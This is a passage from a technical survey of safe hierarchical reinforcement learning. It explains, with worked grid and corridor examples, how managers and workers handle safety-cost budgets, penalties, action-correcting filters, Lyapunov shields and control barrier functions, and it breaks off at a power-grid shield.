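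Rare events are harder to correct for, because every network may have learned from the same lucky data. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies workers that learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. In one of its mazes, teleporters send the robot to one of three exits at random, and the goal is unreachable from some of them. A few recorded trajectories reached the goal quickly by luck, so an ordinary planner treats the teleporter as a shortcut. The paper's planner instead checks everywhere the recorded trajectories went after reaching a waypoint, and avoids the waypoint if any of those places is a dead end.

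Their work concerns reaching the goal, not safety costs, but a rare accident could mislead a cost estimate in the same way. If one trip in 50 ends in a damaging fall, there is a 67% chance that 20 recorded trips contain no falls. The cost network would then have no evidence that the trip is dangerous, whatever value of $\alpha$ the designer chose.

The alternative is to test the worker on each edge. *PRM-RL* (2017) describes a planner that runs 20 trials between two points and connects them only if the worker succeeds in at least 85% of them. *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* (2019) describes a later version that connects two points only if the worker consistently travels between them without a collision. On one large map, about half of 1.4 million candidate edges qualified. Trials avoid the errors of a prediction network, but longer routes need a higher threshold. If the worker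 succeeds on each edge 85% of the time, independently of the other edges, it completes a ten-edge path only about 20% of the time.

Even a planner that always respects its limit keeps only its estimated cost within that limit. Parimi and Williams acknowledge that their budget applies to predicted risk and that prediction errors distort it. The estimates are also specific to one worker. If the designer retrains the worker to move faster, its trips may have higher safety costs than the network predicts, and the planner will keep using the old routes until someone updates the network.

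### How far apart to place the waypoints

A manager that checks only whether the waypoints are safe can miss hazards between them. In the grid, (1, 0) and (5, 0) are both safe, but the direct route between them crosses all three hazardous cells. CoSHRL's estimates cover the whole trip, so an accurate network would predict a cost of 3 here. CoSHRL still couldn't change the route without adding another waypoint.

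The estimates are also less reliable for long trips, since the worker trained only on short ones. Lu and colleagues cap the distance between waypoints because the distance estimates are precise only locally. Closer waypoints give the manager more control over the route but also more trips to check. With a waypoint in every cell, the manager would choose nearly every step, and the robot would lose much of the benefit of having a worker.

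Rules that make planners faster can undo a safe plan. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* describes a planner that sends the worker directly to the goal if the predicted distance is within a set number of steps, and otherwise to the farthest waypoint within that range. With a range of eight steps, the planner would skip both corner waypoints in the grid and send the worker straight to the subgoal, six steps away through the patch. A designer adding a cost check to such a planner would need to apply it to the trips the worker actually makes, including those that skip a waypoint.

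## Passing the cost to the worker as a budget or a penalty

Extra waypoints could not help in the corridor with the wet floor, because a worker that loses a point per step will run no matter which waypoints the manager sets. The worker itself has to account for the safety cost there. A designer can give it a budget, which caps the cost it may incur on the way to a subgoal, or a penalty, which subtracts cost from its reward.

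### A subgoal with an allowance

In the most direct design, the manager sends an allowance $b$ along with each subgoal $g$. The worker then solves a small CMDP of its own:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r^{in}(s_t,g)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b.$$

$r^{in}$ is the intrinsic reward, and both sums cover only the steps the worker spends on this subgoal. The worker's policy $\pi(a \mid s,g,b)$ chooses an action based on the state, the subgoal and the allowance. In the corridor, a worker with an allowance of 0 would walk across the wet floor and take nine steps, while a worker with an allowance of 3 would run and take six.

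This design would also handle the job with four subtasks and a total limit of 5. The manager sends an allowance of 3 with one subgoal and 0 with the others, so the worker takes one shortcut. The worker's input doesn't need to include the number of remaining subtasks or the safety cost of earlier ones, because the manager accounts for both when it sets the allowance. If the third shortcut saves more steps than the first, the manager can keep the allowance for the third.

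Pankayaraj and Varakantham considered this design but rejected it. Costs are usually continuous, so the manager would have infinitely many pairs of subgoal and allowance to choose from. Splitting the total limit is also hard, because small allowances make the worker needlessly cautious and large ones may let the total cost exceed the limit. They also warn that a worker with the usual distance reward may stop short of its subgoal to save cost. Lu and colleagues, who designed CoSHRL, add that the worker would have to perform well at any allowance the manager sent. In their view, existing results in constrained reinforcement learning could provide neither such a worker nor a reliable way to split the limit.

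The number of pairs is the least serious of these problems. Pankayaraj and Varakantham's manager picks from a short list of subgoals, so adding a continuous allowance would change its task a lot. However, HIRO's manager already outputs several continuous numbers, and an allowance would add one more. A designer could also round the allowances to whole numbers. For example, seven subgoals and six allowances, from 0 to 5, make only 42 pairs.

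The manager can also choose the subgoal separately from the budget, instead of choosing among pairs. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) addresses planning problems in which a limited budget has to last through a series of decisions. The upper level first picks a subgoal. A second learned policy then takes the situation and the chosen subgoal as input and allocates a whole number between 0 and the remaining budget.

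### One policy for many allowances

Several methods train a single policy that works at many cost limits. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) builds on the budgeted Markov decision process, a 2016 framework. Its policy takes the current budget $\beta$ as an input and outputs an action and the budget for the next step, so the designer can change the budget while the system is running.

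To pick an action, the policy compares the expected reward and cost of each option. If the budget falls between the costs $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the two best candidates, the policy mixes them, and takes the more costly one with probability

$$p = \frac{\beta - q_1}{q_2 - q_1}.$$

In the grid example, the detour costs 0 and the direct route costs 3. Splitting the limit of 5 equally gives each of the four subtasks a budget of 1.25, so $p$ is 5/12. This is the same probability as in the earlier calculation for a limit on average cost, but now the policy computes it from the budget, so nobody has to work it out for each job.

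Carrara and colleagues could not guarantee that training converges. Convergence is normally ensured when each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, and they proved that their update rule lacks this property. Training did converge in their experiments on a spoken dialogue system and simulated driving. To make the policy respond properly to its budget, they drew the starting budget at random from the whole range and gave the budget its own part of the network, so that a large state description wouldn't outweigh a single number.

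A budget that holds only on average may be too weak for some safety requirements. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim to keep every episode within the limit. They add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state and update it after each step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_c}, \qquad z_0 = d,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the step and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. They set $\gamma_c$ to 1 in their experiments, so $z_t$ is simply the limit minus the cost so far. Once $z_t$ falls below zero, a large fixed penalty replaces the normal reward at every step. With an infinite penalty, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1, provided that any policy can. Real training needs a finite penalty. In their tests, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but values of 10,000 and above brought some back, which they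 attribute to numerical problems.

Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and tested them at 40 and 80. These policies stayed within the budget more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60, which exceeded it in some episodes. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the policy's input in a double-pendulum balancing task, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed far worse. The worker in the four-subtask example had to hold back for the same reason.

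Sootla and colleagues showed on simple tasks that their method, Sauté RL, doesn't need retraining when the limit changes. Lu and colleagues still wrote in 2024 that every current method did. They mention Sauté RL, but object that it prevents only worst-case violations and can't handle several constraints at once. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't treat multiple constraints and that their method doesn't prevent violations during training.

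Two other methods also adapt to new limits. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a policy by trial and error, then applies it without retraining to limits not seen in training. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a policy from recorded data instead. That policy's actual cost rose and fell with the requested limit, and levelled off when the limit exceeded the highest cost in the data.

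A simpler policy in the same comparison imitated recorded actions, with the limit added to its input. It adapted reasonably well to limits within the range of the data. Above that range, its cost rose steeply in one task and its reward dropped sharply in others. Adding $b$ to a worker's input therefore doesn't by itself ensure sensible behavior at every value of $b$. It is safer for the manager to send only allowances within the range the worker was trained on.

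Researchers are still studying budget-conditioned policies in late 2026. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains language-model agents whose input text includes both the initial budget and what remains of it. The agents' budget-aware behaviour carried over to budgets and environments they had not trained on. These budgets limit steps, generated text and calls to outside tools, which an agent can largely control by doing less, whereas a robot has less control over whether it slips.

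These policies largely answer the objection that no policy can serve many allowances. But they receive one budget for a whole episode, while a worker in a hierarchy would have to respond to every combination of subgoal and allowance, which requires much more varied training.

### Splitting the total limit

If the worker keeps to its allowance on average in every subtask, the average total can't exceed the sum of the allowances:

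$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i C_i\Big] = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[C_i] \le \sum_i b_i \le d,$$

where $C_i$ is the cost of subtask $i$ and $b_i$ is its allowance. This holds even if the costs depend on each other, as when wet floors make several trips dangerous on the same day. Any fixed split that adds up to $d$ is therefore safe on average, but it may be wasteful. If the worker has to respect its allowance on every trip, four equal shares of 1.25 don't pay for a single shortcut with a cost of 3. The job then takes 40 steps instead of 36.

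A manager could try to waste less by updating the split as it goes. Suppose the limit is 5 and there are two subtasks, with allowances of 3 and 2. The floor in the first subtask costs either 0 or 6, with equal probability, so the worker meets its allowance of 3 on average. The manager subtracts the actual cost from the limit and gives the rest to the second subtask. Half the time it has 5 left, and the other half it has −1 left but can't send an allowance below 0. If the worker uses its full allowance in the second subtask, the average total is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, which breaks the limit even though the worker met each allowance on average.

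Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) point out in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that tracking the exact remaining budget enforces a limit in a deterministic environment but fails in a random one. They propose tracking a different quantity when outcomes are random. In the example, the manager would only need to subtract the allowance of 3 instead of the actual cost. The second subtask would then always get 2, and the average total would be 5.

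Brahmanage and Kumar also estimate the lowest cost that any policy could achieve from a given state, and rule out actions whose lowest possible cost exceeds the remaining budget. Their system learns these estimates from recorded data, separately from the reward. It matched or beat earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on a navigation task that used records of real ship traffic. The system has a single level, but a manager could use similar estimates to split a budget among subtasks. For example, if the manager has a budget of 5 and the lowest possible costs of four subtasks are 0, 1, 0 and 2, it has to reserve 3 units and can allocate the other 2 wherever they save the most time.

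Some hierarchies already split monetary budgets exactly. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) plans maintenance over many years. The upper level decides what fraction of the budget to release, and the lower level selects a set of interventions that fits within it. The plan always respects both the annual limit and the limit for the whole period because every intervention has a known price. A robot that crosses a wet floor can only estimate the safety cost in advance, and it may exceed a budget of 0 by accident. Safety costs also differ in this way from the budgets in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*, which the planner spends deliberately.

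*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) comes closer to a manager that sends out safety allowances. An automatic controller adjusts the agent's safety budget during training to reduce violations. One version uses a standard feedback controller, and the other uses Q-learning to choose the budget. The Q-learning version resembles a manager that sends an allowance but no subgoal. None of these systems both learns how to split a safety limit and has a worker that pursues subgoals, so the hardest part of the objection remains unanswered.

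### How HiLiTE uses a penalty

Pankayaraj and Varakantham's own method, HiLiTE, doesn't use allowances. The manager alone is responsible for the total limit, and the worker tries to reach each subgoal at a low cost. The worker picks actions to maximise

$$Q_L(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_L^C(s,a).$$

$Q_L$ is the intrinsic reward the worker can expect after action $a$ in state $s$. $Q_L^C$ is a cost critic, a learned estimate of the cost still to come, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that cost. The penalty therefore covers expected future costs as well as immediate ones, so the worker incurs a penalty for stepping towards a pit, even before it falls in.

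For the manager, HiLiTE adapts a single-level method that Satija, Amortila and Pineau published in 2020. That method turns a limit on the whole episode into a condition on each state. It uses two estimates of cost: a forward estimate of what the agent will incur from now on, and a backward estimate of what it has incurred to get here. In HiLiTE, the manager's condition is

$$\overleftarrow{V}^{\,C}_{u}(s) + V^C_u(s) - V^C_l(s) \le d.$$

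The first term is the backward estimate, the second is the forward estimate, and $V^C_l(s)$ is the worker's predicted cost for the current subtask. Both of the manager's estimates include the current subtask's cost, so the formula subtracts it once.

In the earlier job with a limit of 5, suppose the first subtask cost 3. The manager is considering a second subgoal that would also cost 3, with no costs expected afterwards. The backward estimate is 3 + 3 = 6 and the forward estimate is 3, so the total is 6 + 3 − 3 = 6, which is over the limit. A subgoal the worker can reach at no cost gives 3 + 0 − 0 = 3, so the manager can choose it.

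The backward estimate is an average over all the ways of reaching a state. If half of the episodes reach a doorway at a cost of 0 and half at a cost of 6, the estimate there is 3. With a limit of 5, the manager could then pick a subgoal that costs 2, and half of the episodes would end with a total of 8, even though the average would be exactly 5. HiLiTE can therefore enforce a limit on average cost, but unlike Sauté RL, it doesn't track the cost of each individual episode.

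The system has to learn the backward estimate from ordinary experience, which runs forwards. This works if the agent's visits to states settle into a single stable pattern. This isn't obvious in a hierarchy, because the manager determines where the worker's trips start, and the worker determines where the manager next decides. Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that the visits settle at both levels if every trip ends after finitely many steps and the distribution of starting states stays the same.

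One step of the proof bounds the average time the worker takes to return to a state. If no trip lasts more than $T$ steps, and a trip passes through the state with probability $\alpha$, this average is at most $T/\alpha$. For example, if trips last at most 20 steps and one in ten passes through the state, the worker takes at most 200 steps on average to return.

The safety guarantee of the 2020 method then carries over to the manager, but only if the cost estimates are accurate. Pankayaraj and Varakantham themselves criticise the single-level version because accurate estimates are hard to obtain in long tasks with several stages. In a hierarchy, the manager makes fewer decisions and its estimates may be easier to learn, but they also depend on a worker whose costs change during training.

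### Why a worker may stop short of its subgoal

A penalty or an allowance can teach the worker to give up when its reward is the negative distance to the subgoal. Suppose the subgoal is six cells ahead in a corridor, the fifth cell is hazardous and has a cost of 1, and the manager replaces the subgoal after eight steps. The worker has three obvious choices:

| What the worker does | Distance after each step | Return | Cost |
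|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the start | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | −48 | 0 |
| Stops just before the hazard | 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | −22 | 0 |
| Crosses and reaches the subgoal | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −15 | 1 |

The worker earns 33 more points by reaching its subgoal than by standing still, but it can earn 26 of those without crossing the hazard. Crossing adds only 7 points, so any penalty above 7 makes the worker stop before the hazard. A budget below 1 has a similar effect if the worker has to stay within it on every trip.

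The penalty needed to stop a worker also varies from place to place. If the worker can wait safely one cell from the subgoal with three steps left, going on gains it only 3 points. A penalty of 5 would stop it here but not in the first case, so the designer can't easily find one value of $\lambda$ that suits both.

HiLiTE's worker earns a positive reward only when it reaches the subgoal, so waiting nearby is worth no more than staying at the start. In the earlier grid example, with a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount factor of 0.95, the direct route is worth 0.77 and the detour 0.63. The direct route has a cost of 3, so the worker takes the detour once $\lambda$ is above about 0.05. If there is no detour, it crosses the hazard as long as $\lambda$ is below about 0.26. Between these values, the worker therefore reaches the subgoal in both cases and crosses the hazard only when there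 is no detour. Above 0.26, it gives up wherever there is no detour, so the arrival reward doesn't entirely prevent stopping short.

Rewarding only arrival also slows learning, because feedback is sparser. Results from Gorbov and colleagues suggest how sparse feedback can cause problems when the goal is far away. In a Safety Gym task that gave 1 point only for reaching the goal, a single-level method called CUP scored 1.8. Its cost was 12.9, well under the limit of 40, because the agent mostly stayed where it was. This doesn't always happen, since two other single-level methods scored about 7 and 8 under the same reward. A manager can reduce the risk by choosing subgoals close enough for the worker to find.

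An agent can have a low cost and still fail at the task, like the agents that stayed put in the C-shaped maze. A low cost is therefore a good sign for a worker with a penalty or an allowance only if the worker also reaches its subgoals.

### Results on three small tasks

Pankayaraj and Varakantham tested HiLiTE on three simple maps, where each step into a pit or puddle costs 10. In Four Rooms and Puddle, the agent earns 1,000 points for reaching the goal. In Grid, it earns 5,000 if it picks up a key first and 1,000 if it doesn't. They compared HiLiTE with an ordinary hierarchy that ignores cost and with two single-level methods, the 2020 method with backward estimates and one that uses Lyapunov functions to help keep the expected cost within bounds.

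| Task | Cost limit | HiLiTE | Backward estimates, single level | Lyapunov method, single level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 30 | Within the limit, with the same reward as the ordinary hierarchy | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| Grid | 60 and 90 | Well within both limits, with almost the reward of the ordinary hierarchy | Within the limits, with much less reward | Within the limits, with much less reward |
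| Puddle | 20 in the text, 30 in the plot titles | Within the limit, with the best reward of the methods that respected it | Did not reach the goal | Exceeded the limit at first, then stopped reaching the goal |

In Grid, HiLiTE did about equally well with three subgoals and with seven. This is encouraging, because a designer may not know in advance how many a task needs. The single-level methods broke the limit in Four Rooms and gave up most of the reward in Grid. A hierarchy that takes cost into account avoided both failures.

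The tasks are small, though. Four Rooms and Grid have a limited number of squares, the subgoals are marked on the map, and the pits don't move. Even Puddle, where positions are continuous, is a flat map with one agent. Pankayaraj and Varakantham report the results as learning curves and don't state the value of $\lambda$, so we can't tell how carefully a designer would have to choose it. They also compare only complete methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the worker's penalty and how much from the manager's condition.

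### What a fixed penalty guarantees

A worker with a fixed penalty doesn't incur cost for nothing. Let $R(\pi)$ be the intrinsic return of policy $\pi$ and $C(\pi)$ its expected cost, and suppose that $\pi$ maximises $R - \lambda C$. For any policy $\pi'$ whose cost is the same or lower,

$$R(\pi') \le R(\pi) - \lambda\big(C(\pi) - C(\pi')\big) \le R(\pi).$$

So no policy earns more at the same or a lower cost, which means the worker has found the best policy for a limit equal to its own cost. The designer can't choose that limit and learns it only after training. Carrara and colleagues make the same criticism of weighted sums in general. A car maker that combines speed and crashes into one score can't control which trade-off the best policy will make.

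Some useful trade-offs also can't be achieved with any value of $\lambda$. For example, the grid could have a third route that takes nine steps and has a cost of 1. With a loss of 1 point per step, the detour earns $-10$, the new route earns $-9-\lambda$ and the direct route earns $-6-3\lambda$. The new route beats the detour only if $\lambda$ is below 1, and it beats the direct route only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5, so no penalty makes the worker choose it. A worker with an allowance of 1 or 2 per trip would choose it, because it is the best route within that limit.

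If the allowance of 1 has to hold only on average, mixing routes does slightly better. The worker could take the direct route on a third of its trips and the detour on the rest, for an average of 8.67 steps. Each direct trip would still incur a cost of 3, which may not be acceptable.

A fixed penalty also doesn't depend on the rest of the job. In the four-subtask example, the worker takes every shortcut when $\lambda$ is below 4/3 and none when it is above. HiLiTE's manager can respond by choosing different subgoals, as CoSHRL's planner does, but it can't make the worker more cautious on a particular trip.

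Designers can make the penalty a Lagrange multiplier, which the algorithm raises during training while the cost is over the limit and lowers otherwise. This controls the average cost, but individual episodes may still vary widely. In the double pendulum task of Sootla and colleagues, two methods that constrain average cost learned to pursue reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost was within the limit, but some episodes were nearly as unsafe as those of an agent that ignored cost.

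### Constraints on the worker and penalties on surprise

Other designs make the lower level responsible for the limit itself. Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann (2023), in *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate planning from control and put the constrained optimisation at the lower level. In simulations, their hierarchy respected its constraints and still performed well in situations where safety constraints made a single-level policy worse at the task. HiLiTE instead puts the limit at the top level and only a penalty at the lower level. Constraining the lower level gives direct control over how the robot moves, but if the constraint applies to one subtask at a time, the designer still has to keep the total cost across subtasks acceptable.

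SPEIS, a navigation method from 2024, also has a policy for subgoals and a separate safe policy that acts. The safe policy maximises its reward while trying to stay within a limit on total cost, and the subgoals help it to reach distant goals. In tests with simulated cars and several Safety Gym robots, SPEIS had far fewer collisions than competing methods and reached its goals much more often. In this design, subgoals compensate for the tendency of a constrained agent to explore too little. (Safe HIRO, which changes the worker's actions as it moves, comes up in the next section.)

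Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, penalise unpredictable outcomes instead of a stated cost. They start from option-critic, which trains its options on the task reward. After each step, the program compares its earlier estimate of the return with a new one based on what just happened. The difference, $\delta$, is called the temporal-difference error. Each option then maximises

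$$Q(s_0,\omega_0) - \psi\, \mathbb{E}[\delta^2],$$

where $s_0$ and $\omega_0$ are the initial state and option, $Q$ is the expected return, and $\psi$ sets the strength of the penalty. Large errors mean that the outcome is hard to predict, so a higher $\psi$ makes the option more averse to risk. The penalty affects how an option acts but not when it ends.

Jain and colleagues first tested this in a four-room grid with a patch of frozen squares. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and a normal step earns 0. A step onto a frozen square earns a random amount between −15 and 15, so the average is also 0. Ordinary option-critic took the shortest route, which crossed the ice. With $\psi = 0.05$, the agent went around the ice, and its returns varied less from episode to episode.

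This measure of safety can miss predictable harm. Suppose the robot always breaks a vase when it takes a certain route, and breaking the vase always lowers the reward by 1. Once the program has learned to expect the loss, $\delta$ is close to zero and the extra penalty disappears. The loss still counts through the ordinary reward, but a cost that the reward leaves out affects neither term. Safe Option-Critic would also penalize a harmless square with a random bonus. It is therefore more useful for avoiding gambles than for enforcing a rule such as "never touch the vase".

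The strength of the penalty also has to suit the task. Jain and colleagues tested several values of $\psi$ on three Atari games and compared them with no penalty. With $\psi = 0.10$, the average score rose from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 761 to 925 in Amidar. In Q\*bert, the best setting, $\psi = 0.05$, raised the score from 16,881 to 17,642, a difference that could be chance given how much scores varied between games. With $\psi = 0.25$, the Q\*bert score fell to 298. Jain and colleagues explain that a very high $\psi$ makes agents extremely risk-averse.

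As a possible extension, they suggest training options with different values of $\psi$ and letting the upper level choose how much caution each part of the environment needs. The same idea would work with a stated cost. A designer could train one worker with $\lambda$ below 4/3 and another with $\lambda$ above it. In the four-subtask job, a manager that tracked the total cost could stay within the limit of 5 by calling the low-$\lambda$ worker once and the high-$\lambda$ worker three times.

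## Correcting the worker's actions during execution

A designer can leave the worker's reward unchanged and put a filter between the worker and the motors, rather than using a budget or a penalty to change what the worker learns. The worker proposes an action, the filter checks it, and the robot carries out either the proposal or a safer replacement. In the corridor with the wet floor, the worker could keep proposing to run, and the filter would make the robot walk.

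### The nearest safe action

For continuous actions such as speeds, a common filter is the safety layer. It replaces the worker's proposal $\tilde a_t$ with the closest action whose predicted cost is acceptable:

$$a_t = \arg\min_a \lVert a - \tilde a_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat c(s_t, a) \le c_{\max}.$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s_t$, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost allowed on a single step. A safe proposal passes through unchanged. If the predicted cost is linear in the action, with slope $w$, the answer takes one line of arithmetic:

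$$a_t = \tilde a_t - \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\hat c(s_t,\tilde a_t) - c_{\max}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\Big)\, w.$$

Suppose the worker proposes a forward speed of 1 and a sideways speed of 0.2 on the wet floor. The designer sets the predicted cost equal to the forward speed and limits it to 0.5. The slope $w$ is then (1, 0) and the excess is 0.5, so the correction reduces the forward speed to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed at 0.2. The robot crosses the corridor in nine steps at no safety cost.

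Choosing the safe action nearest to the worker's proposal can leave the robot stuck. In the grid example, the worker at (1, 0) proposes a step into the hazardous patch. If the robot can only step in four directions or stay put, staying put is the nearest safe action, at a distance of 1 from the proposal, compared with 1.41 for a sideways step. The worker then proposes the same step again, so the robot stays at the edge of the patch until the manager changes the subgoal.

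*Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) adds a safety layer that modifies the lower-level policy in a hierarchy. Later work calls this method Safe HIRO. In simulated navigation, the hierarchy kept more of its performance while staying in the safe region than a constrained single-level policy did. The following year, Schmoeller da Roza and colleagues moved the constrained optimisation into the lower level, in the design described earlier.

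Gorbov and colleagues point out that Safe HIRO does nothing to make the subgoals safe. Its manager could place a subgoal in the middle of a hazard, and the robot would stop at the edge. A manager that learns from task reward should gradually drop such subgoals, because a stalled robot earns little. But it has no reason to prefer a subgoal that triggers no corrections to one that triggers many, if both earn the same task reward. A designer could give it one by deducting the size of the corrections from its reward:

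$$r^h_i - \eta \sum_{t=ki}^{ki+k-1} \lVert a_t - \tilde a_t \rVert,$$

where $r^h_i$ is the manager's usual reward and $\eta$ is a weight. The worker's reward would stay the same, and the manager would learn to send it where the filter rarely has to act.

### Collisions between safe waypoints

A filter is also useful when the manager's plan is already safe. *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) considers a sweeping robot that has to reach its charger without hitting walls or cats. A planner with a map finds a collision-free path and breaks it into waypoints. The worker is rewarded for reducing its distance to the current waypoint, with no term for collisions. It often strays from the planned path, and can then hit a cat between two safe waypoints. A follow-up, *Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of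 a vehicle making a U-turn. The planner doesn't account for what the controller can do, so the planned turn may be too sharp to follow.

The HiSaRL paper deals with this by estimating how far the robot can stray. The tool is a Lyapunov function $V$, which assigns a number to the robot's state relative to the waypoint, $x$. It has to satisfy three conditions:

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq 0, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t).$$

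We can picture $V$ as height in a bowl with the waypoint at the bottom. Every step takes the robot lower, so a robot that starts below some height $C$ never climbs back up to it. The states below that height form the region of attraction of waypoint $g$:

$$\mathrm{ROA} = \{\, g + x : V(x) < C \,\}.$$

From anywhere in this region, the worker ends up at the waypoint without leaving the region. It may swing wide or overshoot, but it won't hit anything if the region is free of obstacles. The planner therefore rejects any waypoint whose region contains an obstacle.

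$V$ can be found without knowing the robot's physics. Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan trained a neural network on a million recorded transitions of the finished worker, then checked the three conditions on 200,000 others. Over five training runs, the conditions failed in at most 0.3% of cases. This rate measures how well the network learned a Lyapunov function, not how often the robot collides. They acknowledge that a function learned this way gives no verifiable guarantee.

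During execution, a shield monitors the regions around the last waypoint reached and the next one. While the robot is in either region, it heads for the next waypoint. If it leaves the first region without entering the second, the shield makes the first waypoint the subgoal again, and the worker drives back. The shield changes the subgoal rather than editing actions directly. It relies on the worker's own ability to return, so there is no need to train a separate recovery policy.

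This scheme doesn't fully protect a robot moving between waypoints, because a region of attraction only describes a robot heading for that region's own waypoint. A robot going from waypoint A to waypoint B may still be in A's region and not yet in B's, and then neither region limits where it goes next. The shield reacts only after the robot has left A's region, when that region no longer guarantees its return, so the robot can still hit obstacles just outside the edge.

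The follow-up method closes most of this gap by checking the region for the robot's actual target at every step. It tries several possible targets along the line between two waypoints. For each target, it finds the smallest region of attraction that contains the robot's current state and draws a circle around that region. It discards every circle that touches a hazard and sends the robot toward the target with the largest remaining circle, because small regions make the robot slow. Xiong and colleagues tested the method in cluttered Safety Gym arenas on robots including a quadruped with 58 degrees of freedom. Robots using it reached the goal more often than those using constrained reinforcement learning methods, with significantly fewer violations.

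Xiong and colleagues tested the original system by comparing the worker alone with the protected worker over 1,000 simulations. The four tasks were flight, the sweeping robot, merging into a lane and changing lanes. They found a significant drop in safety violations but presented it in a bar chart without counts, so the size of the improvement is hard to determine.

Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan also tested the shield against deliberate interference. The robot had to pass between cats, and straying more than 30 cm from the plan meant hitting one. They added noise to the worker's inputs, chosen to push the robot off course. The robot stayed less than 15 cm from the plan when the shield's own inputs were left alone. When they corrupted the shield's inputs too, the deviations grew, and the first collision came with 4 cm of noise on 60% of the steps. A filter like this needs accurate inputs,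 and an attack or a faulty sensor that corrupts the worker's inputs may well corrupt the filter's too.

### Control barrier functions

A filter that checks only the next step can approve an action that makes a later accident unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 15 metres ahead, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the filter checks every tenth of a second, the next two metres of road look safe, even though the car needs 25 metres to stop.

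Control barrier functions prevent this by measuring how much room for safe action is left. The designer picks a function $b(s)$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the car, a good choice is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance,

$$b = D - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 8},$$

where $D$ is the distance and $v$ is the speed. At 40 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, $b$ is 15. At 25 metres it is 0, and the car has to brake fully from there on.

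The filter then limits how fast $b$ may fall. Let the state change at the rate $f(s) + g(s)a$, where $f$ is what happens without any action and $g(s)a$ is what the action adds. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, use the standard definition, under which $b$ is a control barrier function if every safe state has an available action with

$$L_f b(s) + L_g b(s)\,a + \alpha(b(s)) \ge 0.$$

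The first two terms add up to the rate at which $b$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases from there. With $\alpha(b) = 0.5\,b$, for example, $b$ can fall at up to 7.5 per second when it is 15, at up to 0.5 per second when it is 1, and not at all when it is 0. A system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies this condition stays in the safe set.

Ahmad and colleagues prefer this condition to a CMDP's limit on average cost because systems such as cars must stay safe at every moment.

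In their hierarchy, many vehicles share a road network. The upper level picks a skill for each vehicle, and the lower level carries it out until it succeeds or runs out of time. Instead of correcting a finished proposal, the lower level gets its action by solving a small optimisation problem at each step:

$$\min_a \; a^\top H a + F^\top a \quad \text{subject to the barrier conditions for everything nearby}.$$

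A neural network sets $H$, $F$ and the parameters of the constraints from what the vehicle observes. Ahmad and colleagues also include a condition that draws the vehicle towards the end state of its skill. This condition can be relaxed when necessary, but the barrier conditions can't. The worker therefore learns to drive within limits that hold from the start of training, and its intrinsic reward needs no safety term. The upper level's reward does include a penalty for violations, which encourages that level to choose skills that don't lead vehicles into conflict.

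In simulations where many vehicles had to cross each other's paths, the method reached a success and safety rate of at least 95% and also beat existing methods on performance. A rate below 100% wouldn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that each constraint holds when it first applies. A pedestrian who steps out 10 metres in front of the car makes $b$ negative immediately, and no action can restore it in time. The theorem also assumes that the controller obeys the condition continuously, whereas a program picks an action at intervals.

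*Bresa* (2025), a method for robots, addresses the interval between decisions. It trains a separate network, called a safety critic, to estimate the risk of actions, and runs it as part of low-level control, more often than the policy that performs the task. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 10 centimetres between decisions made ten times a second, while a critic that runs 100 times a second could react after 1 centimetre.

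### A runtime shield for a power grid

Some actions have no meaningful distance between them in the ordinary sense. An operator of a power grid can disconnect a line or leave it connected, and nothing lies in between. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, adapts the idea of the nearest safe action to this case. A learned policy proposes a change to the grid. The shield simulates one step ahead and rejects the change if any line would exceed its limit. It then looks for a safe action that differs from the proposal in as few control changes as possible:

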